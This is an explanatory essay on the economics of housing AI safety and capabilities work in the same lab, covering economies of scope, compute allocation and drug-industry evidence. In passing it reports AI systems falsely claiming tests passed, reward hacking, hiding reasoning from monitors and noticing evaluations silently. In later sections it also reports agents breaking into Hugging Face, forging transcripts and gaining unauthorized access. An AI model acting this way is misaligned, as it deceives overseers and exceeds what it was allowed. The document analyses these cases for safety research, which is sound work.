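# Safety and capabilities work in the same AI lab: when they help and when they displace each other

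## What safety and capabilities teams do, and why they share a company

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each employs people to do capabilities work, which is research and engineering meant to make models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Each also employs people to do safety work, which is meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm. Both kinds of work draw on the same models, money and compute, the computing power that a lab divides among training, experiments and serving customers. People who study the labs disagree about whether this sharing helps safety work or holds it back, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly how a model is made.

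### How a lab makes a frontier model

Models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are neural networks, which are made of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes these strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and divides the process into stages.

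Developers first gather text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and junk. At this stage, safety staff can also remove passages that contain dangerous knowledge. Developers then pretrain the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and it learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained in how to deal with a user.

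Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the outputs they want and penalizes those they don't. The reward may come from people who compare answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Much safety work happens at this stage, because developers can reward a refusal to help build a weapon the same way they reward a working program. Much of that work is called alignment, which tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports alignment improvements throughout training, from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

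Labs test models while they are still training them. A lab saves snapshots of the model during training, and may keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards so that evaluators can see what the model would do for an unrestricted user. Anthropic describes both kinds of version in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that reports how it trained and tested the models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the corresponding section for their November successors contains no meaningful differences. Some tests now take place before a lab's own employees get the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block Astra from internal use, then a period of restricted access before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

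Before release, engineers build the model into a larger system with a chat interface, web access and other tools, and add filters that block harmful requests or answers. After release, the lab monitors how the system behaves and updates it.

### The main kinds of safety work

Alignment training is the kind of safety work closest to ordinary model-building. Anthropic post-trains each model toward what it calls a constitution, its description of the values it wants Claude to act on. Its Alignment team develops methods, training environments and datasets for this training, as Anthropic's *Alignment* page explains, and also tests the results. Progress is uneven; on the company's automated audit of behavior, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, another earlier model.

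Interpretability is the attempt to read a model's internal workings directly. One tool, the Jacobian lens, uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a body of text to get one linear map for each layer of the network, which translates the layer's activity into concepts a person can read. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activity into clusters, fitted a separate Jacobian to each, and combined them with learned weights that in practice discard the bad clusters. The improved lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. With a two-step question, for instance, it might show the answer to the first step even though the model never wrote it down.

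The need for that ability has become more urgent. Safety staff have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved from a long-term effort to explain networks completely to work likely to help within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

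Evaluations for dangerous abilities test what a malicious user could do with a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at Google DeepMind. The lab defines a set of tasks that stand in for a kind of misuse, sets the score at which misuse becomes a serious possibility, and prepares protections before a model reaches that score. Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1 illustrates such a threshold. The company concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held the second conclusion "with some uncertainty", and released the public version with the biological safeguards it had used for the previous one.

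Safeguards and monitoring limit the damage a model can do, however its training turned out. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is open to anyone and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos, where some of those filters are looser. Anthropic accepts that Fable's cybersecurity filters will also block some harmless requests. Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI automatically monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behavior, both inside and outside the company, and the internal system alerts people who can halt a job. OpenAI says the external monitoring comes at "significant compute cost". Developers combine these protections because each sometimes fails. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

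### A task with two possible labels

Suppose a company's AI agent is asked to repair a program. It edits the code, never runs the tests, and reports that all of them pass. An engineer at the lab then builds training exercises that penalize such reports, and the next model makes fewer of them. An alignment researcher would call this safety work, because a model that lies about its own work is hard to oversee. But customers also pay for agents whose reports they can trust, so a product manager could reasonably count the same month of labor and the same chips as capabilities work. In a similar real case, Anthropic lists a lower rate of false claims to have completed tasks among the alignment findings for Mythos 5.1.

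Data cleaning raises the same difficulty. In its summary of Astra's training content, published under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says that it filtered audio and video "for quality and safety". In its system card, OpenAI says that reinforcement learning lets models both give more helpful answers and better resist attempts to get around safety rules. Alignment has also become a selling point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announcement introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

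The two kinds of work are still distinct. A filter that turns away a legitimate biologist makes the product worse for that customer, and speeding up a chip program doesn't make a model more honest. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer, either. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* notes that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, but their stronger reasoning may also make them better at deceiving people. Astra fits that description fairly well. OpenAI found it better aligned than its predecessor and more resistant to manipulation by users, but also harder to monitor, because it is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there.

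Because the line between safety and capabilities work is blurred, any figure for the share of its staff or compute that a lab gives to safety depends on how someone labeled tasks like the false test report. Two labs doing the same work could publish quite different figures.

### Three ways to house safety research

A lab can put safety researchers inside the teams that build models, which suits work that changes the model itself. OpenAI, for example, built its protections for users under 18 into Astra's post-training, where they compete with the other goals of post-training.

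A lab can also give safety researchers their own team. Anthropic's *Research* page lists separate groups for alignment, interpretability and the effects of AI on society, along with a Frontier Red Team, whose job is to stress-test models to find the full extent of their abilities. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. People on these teams work for the same company as those who build the models, but they are responsible for different results.

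The third place to do safety work is an outside organization, such as a university, a government institute or a nonprofit. METR, an independent evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, and its findings matched Anthropic's assessment that the risk was low.

Most safety research at the large labs mixes these arrangements. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in outsiders for some. The improved Jacobian lens came out of an Anthropic fellowship program, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, so people elsewhere can build on it. Labs also fund outside research. In June 2026, Google DeepMind and partners announced a $10 million funding call for research on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact.

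The case for some separation between the teams is clearest in testing. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team apart from the people who develop the protections, since someone who missed an attack when designing a filter tends to miss it again when testing it. They would accept either a separate expert team within the company or external partners. A separate in-house team may well fix shared blind spots, but it does less about pressure from a shared employer, who gains from an early release and sets both teams' budgets. Outsiders avoid that pressure but have less information about the company's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and protect most advanced models, particularly those that a company uses only internally.

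### Cost, amount and effect on the world

Arguments about putting safety and capabilities teams in the same company often mix up three questions: whether it lowers the cost of a given piece of safety work, whether it raises or lowers the amount of safety work done, and whether it makes the world safer. An example with invented numbers shows how the arrangement can help in one of these respects and hurt in another.

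Suppose an independent institute wants to study how advanced models deceive their users. It has no such model and must pay for one, so each study costs $10 million. A frontier lab already has the model and engineers who understand it, so it can do the same study for $4 million. Now suppose donors would have given the institute $40 million, enough for four studies, but give nothing once the lab takes up the subject. The lab's managers, who have other uses for the money, set aside $12 million, enough for three. Fewer studies get done, even though each one costs less.

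The world might still be better off if the three studies concern a model that the lab is about to release, and lead it to fix a fault that four studies of an older model would have missed. A more generous lab might spend $24 million and complete six studies. But if one of them also produces a training method that brings the next model forward by half a year, before anyone has worked out how to contain its new abilities, the danger has grown even though safety work has become cheaper and more plentiful.

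The questions also call for different evidence. One can in principle measure cost by comparing two budgets for the same study. Estimating how much research a lab adds requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. A researcher who joins a lab may have left a university post in the same field, in which case the lab's headcount overstates what it has added. The effect on the world is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how rival labs respond and on harms that may not occur for years, if at all.

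### What each side expects

Supporters of keeping safety and capabilities teams in the same company first argue that it saves money. Inside a lab, safety researchers can study unreleased models, snapshots from the middle of training and versions without safeguards, using tools that someone else has already paid for. They also work near the people who will train the next model, so a finding can arrive in time to change that model. Economists call the saving an economy of scope, which occurs when one organization produces two things for less than two separate organizations would spend. Supporters usually expect the company to do more safety work as a result, reasoning that companies do more of what is cheap and useful to them.

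Critics mostly accept that the tools are better but doubt the second step. Chips running a safety experiment can't also train a product or serve a paying customer, and managers can measure revenue far more easily than catastrophes avoided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, and that developers have incentives to withhold important information. Researchers who depend on such a company for pay and promotion may drift toward problems that help it sell products. Critics also cite OpenAI, which has set up and then dissolved dedicated safety teams.

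Safety work can also displace capabilities work. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* article reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements. A supporter can read this as proof that safety concerns carry weight inside a lab, though a critic can reply that it took an incident to bring about a two-week pause.

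On the third question, the two camps disagree mainly about what would happen without the safety staff. If other companies would build equally strong models anyway, on about the same schedule, then having careful people involved in building them looks like a clear gain. But if their presence helps a lab attract talent, customers and lenient regulators, and so move faster, that gain has to be weighed against everyone else having less time to prepare.

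## The economics of producing two things in one firm

*Economies of scope* (Panzar and Willig, 1981) set out a theory for measuring the kind of saving that supporters expect from keeping safety and capabilities teams in one company. Panzar and Willig developed the theory with William Baumol in a 1982 book on industry structure. For AI labs, the measured saving depends heavily on what outsiders can rent.

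### The size of the saving

Write S for a lab's safety output, such as a set of finished studies, and K for its capabilities output. C(S,K) is the lowest cost at which one organization can produce both. C(S,0) is the lowest cost of producing the safety output alone, and C(0,K) the lowest cost of producing the capabilities output alone. The degree of scope economies is then

[C(S,0) + C(0,K) − C(S,K)] / C(S,K)

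The numerator is the money that joint production saves, and dividing it by the joint cost turns it into a proportion. A positive value means economies of scope, and a negative value means the two activities interfere with each other enough that producing them separately is cheaper. The measure reaches 1 only in the extreme case where each product alone would cost as much as both together.

Suppose a base model costs 100 to train, in any unit of money. Capabilities research on it costs 40 more, and safety research 10 more. A lab that does both spends 150. If a capabilities company and a safety institute each train their own base model, the company spends 140 and the institute 110, or 250 in total. The measure of economies of scope is (250 − 150)/150, or 0.67. The saving of 100 comes from training one base model instead of two.

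But an institute doesn't necessarily have to train its own model. If it can rent the lab's model for 5, it spends 15 instead of 110, so the separate total falls to 155 and the measure to 0.03. This assumes that the 5 covers real costs, such as the chips and staff the lab needs to serve the institute. If access cost the lab nothing to provide, the fee would only move money from one organization to the other. The true total would then be 150, and there would be no economies of scope.

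Rented access may also be worse than employees' access. If the institute can send the model questions but can't inspect its weights, it might have to spend 30 on research that would cost an insider 10. The total cost of separate production would then be 175, and the measure would be 0.17.

| Arrangement | Capabilities company | Safety institute | Total | Scope economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab does both | – | – | 150 | – |
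| Each trains its own model | 140 | 110 | 250 | 0.67 |
| Institute rents full access | 140 | 15 | 155 | 0.03 |
| Institute rents limited access | 140 | 35 | 175 | 0.17 |

The gain from doing both kinds of work in one lab therefore depends on whether the lab can sell or lend access to its model, and on how good that access is. The usual argument for employing safety researchers inside a lab, that they need the model, is largely also an argument for letting outsiders use it. It favors employment only where outsiders can't get adequate access. Some studies may require access that a lab won't give to anyone outside, because it fears theft of the weights or disclosure of its methods. A lab may also be reluctant to give access to an outside institute likely to find embarrassing faults. In such cases the institute must train its own model, settle for a weaker one or drop the study.

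### Inputs that one team can use without using them up

Panzar and Willig showed that if a firm has economies of scope, its product lines must share some inputs, as Koh and Raval (2025) recount in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*. In *Modelling Cost Complementarities in Terms of Joint Production*, Nehring and Puppe describe the purest kind of shared input, which they call joint public inputs. Once a firm has paid for such an input to make one good, it can use the input for other goods at no further cost.

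One example is the car maker BMW. To build a single 525td, the company has to pay for general overhead, developing the 5-series, designing that model and making the car. A second 525td adds only the cost of making it. A 528i adds its own design and manufacturing costs, but BMW doesn't have to develop the 5-series again.

An interpretability team can study a trained base model's weights while a product team builds on them, and neither leaves less for the other. The same is true of training code and of most of what a company's staff have learned about why training runs fail. Sharing these inputs creates economies of scope. But safety and capabilities teams compete for chip time and for the working hours of good engineers, so whether sharing resources helps safety work depends a good deal on which resources are shared.

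Evidence from manufacturing suggests that firms commonly share inputs across lines of business and that the measured benefit is fairly small. Koh and Raval used surveys from the 1970s in which large American manufacturers reported which capital and management spending belonged to a single line of business and which served the whole firm. About two-thirds of firms reported shared inputs. Koh and Raval estimate that halving these inputs would lower a firm's revenue by 3.4% on average, 2.3% for firms with two or three lines of business and 4.0% for those with ten or more. In their simulated mergers between firms whose products didn't overlap, pooling the shared inputs raised revenue by only 1.5% to 2.4%.

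Knowledge seems to differ from factories and head offices as a shared input. Ding (2023) found that when American manufacturers operating in several industries build up shared knowledge to expand in one, their output in the others rises too. These economies of scope were concentrated in knowledge-intensive industries such as electronics, aerospace, and optical and medical equipment. They were modest across manufacturing as a whole, where a 1% rise in output lowered prices by about 0.04%. A frontier lab is more like the knowledge-intensive industries, and its largest shared input, the base model, may account for much of its spending. The manufacturing averages therefore probably understate what a lab saves compared with an institute that has no access to a model, but they don't show how much it saves compared with an institute that rents access.

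### Cost complementarity

The scope formula compares doing both activities with doing each alone. A lab's managers more often face a smaller decision, such as whether to run one more safety study, and for that they need to know how the cost of the next study changes as capabilities work grows. Economists speak of cost complementarity when producing more of one output lowers the cost of a further unit of the other. In calculus this is a negative cross-derivative:

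∂²C/∂S∂K < 0

Here ∂C/∂S is the cost of one more unit of safety output, and the cross-derivative is the rate at which that cost changes as K rises.

Cost complementarity is a stronger condition than scope economies. If costs are smooth and producing nothing costs nothing, integrating the cross-derivative from zero to S and from zero to K gives C(S,K) − C(S,0) − C(0,K). If the cross-derivative is negative throughout, this integral is also negative, so joint production is cheaper. But scope economies can exist without cost complementarity. In the example above, a lab that has trained its base model faces a cost of 100 + S + K. Scope economies are large, but the next unit of safety research costs 1 however much capabilities work the lab does, so the cross-derivative is zero.

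It can even be positive. Suppose the two teams queue for the same chips and senior engineers, and this congestion adds 0.01 × S × K to the bill:

C(S,K) = 100 + S + K + 0.01·S·K

With 10 units of safety work and 40 of capabilities work, the lab spends 154, compared with the 250 that two organizations would spend if each trained its own model. One more unit of safety work costs 1.4. If capabilities work grows to 400 units, one more unit of safety work costs 5, but the lab's total of 550 is still below the 610 that the two organizations would spend. A supporter could then truthfully tell the public that the lab does safety research more cheaply than an institute with its own model, while the lab's safety staff could be right to complain that each new experiment costs several times what it used to.

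The comparison changes again if an institute rents access for 5 and uses its own chips and staff, spending 15 in total. Separate production then costs 515, less than the 550 for joint production. These numbers are invented, and outside groups may face congestion of their own, but the example illustrates how a lab can lose its economies of scope if the inputs its teams compete for become scarce enough.

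Nehring and Puppe give another reason to expect the gains to come early. They define the synergy between two goods as how much producing one lowers the added cost of producing the other, and argue that it usually shrinks as a firm makes more goods. They illustrate this with a seller who delivers to shops along a single road. If the driver is going to the shop at kilometer 7, stopping at kilometer 5 on the way adds only the cost of unloading. But if the driver already goes to kilometer 8, the shops at 5 and 7 are both on the route, and serving one doesn't make the other cheaper. A safety team that joins a company with one successful product can use a base model the company has already paid for. When the company launches a second product on the same model, the team gains nothing more from the model, though it may well have to wait longer for chips.

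### Cheaper safety work, but not necessarily more of it

Even when economies of scope are large, how much safety work a lab does depends on how its managers divide the inputs that the safety and capabilities teams can't both use at once. The most important of these is compute.

Let x be the share of compute that goes to capabilities work and s the share that goes to safety work, so that x + s = 1. Suppose managers choose the shares that make

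a·ln(x) + b·ln(s)

as large as possible. The numbers a and b express how much they value each activity, and the logarithms build in diminishing returns, since each doubling of an activity's compute adds the same value. At the best split, moving a little compute in either direction gains nothing. This requires a/x = b/s, and since the shares sum to 1, safety's share is b/(a + b).

With a = 19 and b = 1, safety gets 5% of the compute. If a new product makes capabilities work twice as valuable, a rises to 38 and safety's share falls to 1/39, or 2.6%, even though the managers care about safety as much as before.

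The same commercial success may bring in investors who pay for more chips. If the pool doubles from 100 units to 200, safety compute goes from 5 to 5.1 and capabilities compute from 95 to about 195. Whether capabilities work has crowded out safety work depends on the comparison. If the pool had doubled while managers kept their old priorities, safety would have received 10 units, so by that standard it has lost almost half. If the new product had never appeared, there might have been no extra chips, and safety would have stayed at 5. The second comparison seems a fairer measure of what the product caused, but 5.1 units may still not be enough, because the company now has a much more heavily developed model to make safe.

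Even so, economies of scope remain. The safety team works on a base model that someone else paid for, while an institute without access to it would need 100 to train its own. The lab saves because both teams can use the whole model, even though they compete for the input they have to divide.

The model also has an unexpected implication for the supporters' argument that companies do more of what is cheap. Suppose that working inside the lab makes each unit of safety compute three times as productive. The safety term becomes b·ln(3s), which equals b·ln(3) + b·ln(s). The first part is a constant, so managers choose the same 5% as before. The lab gets three times as much safety research but doesn't allocate any more compute to it.

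That result holds only for logarithms. If safety research became cheaper, a lab that wanted only to meet a fixed standard of safety would assign less compute to it, since a third of the chips would now be enough. A lab that regarded safety and capabilities work as close substitutes would move compute toward whichever had become more productive. Fuller models of how companies divide compute are needed to tell which description fits a real lab. The supporters' second step, from cheaper safety research to more of it, requires an assumption about what managers want, which a cost comparison can't provide.

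### Evidence from drug laboratories

The scope formula requires numbers that are not readily available for AI labs. One is the cost of doing frontier safety research without any capabilities work, which hardly any organizations do. Research costs are hard to measure in any field. Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues (2017) point out in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* that researchers differ so much in skill and experience that prices for their work are hard to obtain, and that it is hard to tell which inputs produced which results.

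When economists lack specialized institutions to compare, they often fit a cost function to data from many institutions. The function usually includes a term for the product of each pair of outputs. A negative coefficient on that term means that producing more of one output lowers the marginal cost of the other, which is cost complementarity. Economists can then use the fitted function to estimate what specialized institutions would have spent.

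Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on biomedical and related research, 22 of which examined scope. Positive economies of scope were more common than diseconomies, but the results were mixed enough that they recommend deciding case by case whether to concentrate funding. They suggest that gains could come from sharing equipment and specialist staff and from contact between researchers, and losses from harder coordination and reduced focus. The papers they reviewed generally didn't measure how much each factor mattered.

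Drug companies offer a closer comparison, since they pay for expensive research in the hope of profit. In *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers*, Henderson and Cockburn (1996) used internal records from ten major pharmaceutical firms, which covered the inputs and results of individual research programs between 1961 and 1990. They measured each program's output by the number of important patents it produced, and examined how this varied with the program's size and with the size and variety of the firm's other research.

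Larger research efforts were more productive, partly because of their scale and partly because of their scope. Firms with diverse portfolios could use knowledge from one project in another and were better at picking up knowledge from outside. Both are spillovers, in which one piece of research benefits another without payment. Henderson and Cockburn's 1993 working paper identifies three benefits of placing a program within a larger and more varied research effort: sharing fixed costs, using knowledge across program boundaries, and absorbing spillovers from inside and outside the firm.

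The finding on scope looks more consistent than the one on scale. The 1993 draft found no increasing returns to scale for either programs or whole firms, but *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (Arora, Gambardella and colleagues, 2007) summarizes the published article as finding returns to scale at both levels. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Scale, scope, and spillovers*, the benefits of size appear only in data on individual projects, not in firm-wide totals. Repeating the analysis on AI labs would therefore require project-level records, which outsiders don't have.

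The 1993 draft also contains a warning about comparing companies. Earlier research had found that some drug firms were persistently more productive than others, and Henderson and Cockburn could explain a significant part of this by each firm's mix of research subjects, which changed slowly. A lab that publishes many good safety results may likewise owe some of its record to working on tractable problems.

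Arora and colleagues examined a later stage, in which firms test promising compounds on patients. They followed more than 3,000 American drug projects that began between 1980 and 1994. They were concerned that a firm's success rate reflects which compounds it chooses to test as well as its ability. In their model, a firm starts human trials if the chance of approval multiplied by the expected revenue exceeds the cost of the trials. If trials cost 100, a firm expecting revenue of 1,000 will test any compound with more than a 10% chance, while a firm expecting 400 will require more than 25%. The second firm's trials will tend to succeed more often even if its scientists are no better. After correcting for this selection and for scale and scope, they found that established drug companies still outperformed newly entered biotech firms.

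They also tested whether biotech firms license out their poor compounds and keep the good ones, and found no sign of it. Licensed compounds were as likely to succeed as those the licensors developed themselves. In the rental example, an outside institute might have a similar worry, that a lab will lend it an inferior version of the model. The drug result is mildly reassuring about trade in research in general, but it may not apply to this case, because a biotech firm wants its licensed compound to do well, while a lab may prefer that a safety institute find nothing.

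The mechanism Henderson and Cockburn identified in drug research seems likely to work in an AI lab too. A team that studies how models cheat on tests can learn from the team that builds the tests, just as one drug program can learn from another. The drug results make it plausible that a safety team produces more per dollar in a lab that does varied research.

Other parts of the comparison with drug companies transfer poorly. Henderson and Cockburn compared programs that were all looking for drugs to sell, and they measured each program's success by its patents. Safety research often produces nothing to sell, and patent counts wouldn't measure the disasters it prevents. A closer parallel would be between discovering compounds and checking whether they harm patients, which their study didn't examine. Incentives within the firm are a separate difficulty, which Cockburn, Henderson and Stern investigated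 at drug laboratories in *Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research*.

Spillovers may also benefit the public less in AI labs than in drug firms. Patients presumably gain when a cancer program uses knowledge from a heart-drug program. A company gains when its capabilities team uses knowledge from its safety team, but the public may not if the result is a more dangerous model sooner. Henderson and Cockburn suggest that society might accept some market power in large drug firms in return for their better research. Accepting the same trade-off for AI labs would require knowing whether the research that improves is safety or capabilities work.

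Finally, the evidence on economies of scope is thin even in drug development. In *Economies of Scope in Prescription Drug Development*, Olssen and Demirer note "remarkably little evidence" on the subject, and the main earlier source they name is another Cockburn and Henderson study of ten large firms.

### Why growing together proves little

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, whose work in the 1990s made complementarity a central idea in the study of firms, call two activities complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of the other. Suppose a capabilities program adds 10 to a company's value without a safety program and 14 with one. The two programs are complements, and a change that makes either more attractive gives the company a reason to expand both. Growth in a lab's safety and capabilities teams over the same years does not by itself show that each helps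 the other, though people tend to argue from it when they lack cost data.

Safety and capabilities work can grow together just because a lab gets more funding, so joint growth doesn't show that either helps the other. If the lab with a = 19 and b = 1 doubles its compute from 100 to 200 and keeps the same priorities, capabilities compute goes from 95 to 190 and safety compute from 5 to 10. Both double, although by construction neither raises the return to the other and the two teams compete for the same chips.

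*An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) analyzes the general problem that companies choose their practices for reasons that may be correlated and that an outside researcher can't fully observe. A lab's founders might be unusually worried about catastrophe, which makes them value safety staff, and unusually good at recruiting engineers, which makes capabilities work profitable. Their lab will then have large safety and capabilities teams, whether or not the teams help each other.

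Comparing results instead of growth doesn't remove the difficulty. If labs with strong safety teams also build better products, good management may explain both. The error can also go the other way. If the companies that gain most from capabilities work tend to gain least from safety work, the two will look like substitutes even when they are complements. Athey and Stern show that the direction of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved returns are correlated. They also show that several statistical methods can be wrong in the same direction, so agreement among them is only weak evidence that they are right.

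Their remedy is to estimate the choice of practices and the effect on productivity together, using outside influences unrelated to the hidden returns. For AI labs, one such influence might be a government grant that pays for safety researchers at some companies and not others, for reasons unrelated to how good the companies are. If capabilities output then rose at the companies that received the grant, that would be evidence that safety work complements capabilities work. But there are only a few frontier labs, so a single unusual company could determine the result.

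If safety and capabilities work don't grow at the same time, that also proves little about whether they are complements. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) examines a firm that needs two strongly complementary inputs and pays a fixed cost each time it upgrades either. Such a firm may do best to upgrade them at different dates. Similarly, a lab could sensibly train a much stronger model one year and rebuild its safety tools the next. A critic who looked only at the first year would mistake this plan for neglect, though the lab might also never rebuild the tools.

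Ennen and Richter reviewed the empirical research on complementarity in organizations and found mixed evidence that pairs of management practices complement each other. Gains were clearer from skillfully matching different kinds of resources. For a lab, this suggests asking what particular combinations make possible. For example, what can interpretability researchers with full access to an unreleased model's weights do that neither the researchers nor the model's builders could do alone?

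## What safety researchers gain from working inside a frontier lab

Safety researchers who work for a frontier lab can use its unreleased models and their weights, the snapshots it saves during training, its experiment tools, its records of how people use its products, and advice from the engineers who built these systems. Some can also change how the lab trains its next model. Outsiders can obtain or imitate several of these resources, so what a researcher gains by joining a lab depends on the study they want to run.

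### Anthropic's argument for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason the company exists. Anthropic reasons that scientists rarely make rapid progress without close contact with what they study. It concedes that this alone wouldn't require the largest models, since small ones might be enough, but gives four reasons why they aren't.

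Many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue opposing sides of a question before a judge. Researchers who care about future models need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger.

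Anthropic admitted that its safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It also argued that a company needs institutional knowledge to put safety research into real systems quickly. As an example of restraint, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

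Two of the four reasons are weaker than they look. To learn how a property changes with scale, a researcher needs models of several sizes, and a family of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is often enough. Studying near-human-level systems requires models with that level of ability, but open-weight models may also reach it some time after frontier models do, and outsiders could then study the same problem. The delay matters a great deal if labs deploy the more capable model in the meantime, and much less if the researcher wants to understand a mechanism that will still be there in a year.

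In his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak objects instead that it doesn't discuss the incentives that push founders, funders and employees to accelerate, or whether other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. These are objections to Anthropic's strategy, and the company could be wrong about that and still be right that its researchers learn things they couldn't learn elsewhere.

### Levels of access

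*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to a model. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to words it didn't output.

White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and its activations, the numbers that represent its internal state as it works. The auditor can also train the model further and compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in the input or the weights. The auditor can use gradients to search for failures systematically instead of guessing at prompts. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

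A lab can grant much of this access without handing over the weights, for example by running an auditor's code on its own servers, so employment is one of several ways to get white-box access. But Casper and colleagues wrote about auditing existing models, and none of the access levels they describe gives an outsider a say in how the company trains its next one.

### Unreleased models and their weights

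Access to an unreleased model matters most when a finding could still delay or change the release. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example. The auditors used a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

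activation → text → reconstructed activation

Reinforcement learning trains the pair together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. This training doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training went on, and checked their main cases with independent methods. In the audit, the tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, and an outsider who saw only its answers couldn't tell.

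Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward nearer-term research and now prioritizes work of this kind. Lindsey reports that explaining networks completely has proved difficult, but translating their internal activity into text has proved tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors built on these translation tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

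Lindsey also cites a growing need for forensic work. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalize, but a team inside a lab can put a working monitor into a product within months, so it has good reason to favor work that produces useful results soon. Long-term work on complete explanations may then depend more on universities and other outsiders, who have no product to protect but usually have fewer chips.

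Outsiders can still develop the methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished versions of the tool for popular open models. The interpretability startup Goodfire built probes, simple detectors that read a model's activations, to catch reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating and that the probes can detect it in real time. But outsiders with only a public interface to a closed model can't check whether the same signal appears in that model.

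Studying a model's weights leaves them available for other work, but it requires chips. To build the translation tool for a frontier model, a lab has to train two more models of the same size.

Even investigators on site may not get access to the model they need. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside safety organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, so being an employee would not have solved the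 problem in this case.

Labs have reason to hesitate before lending unusual versions of a model, because lending one with its safeguards off carries some security risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cybersecurity safeguards for testing, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because of a configuration error in an outside evaluator's environment. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there. Anthropic blamed its own alignment work as well as operational security, so the incidents do not prove that outsiders are careless.

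### Checkpoints and the ability to change training

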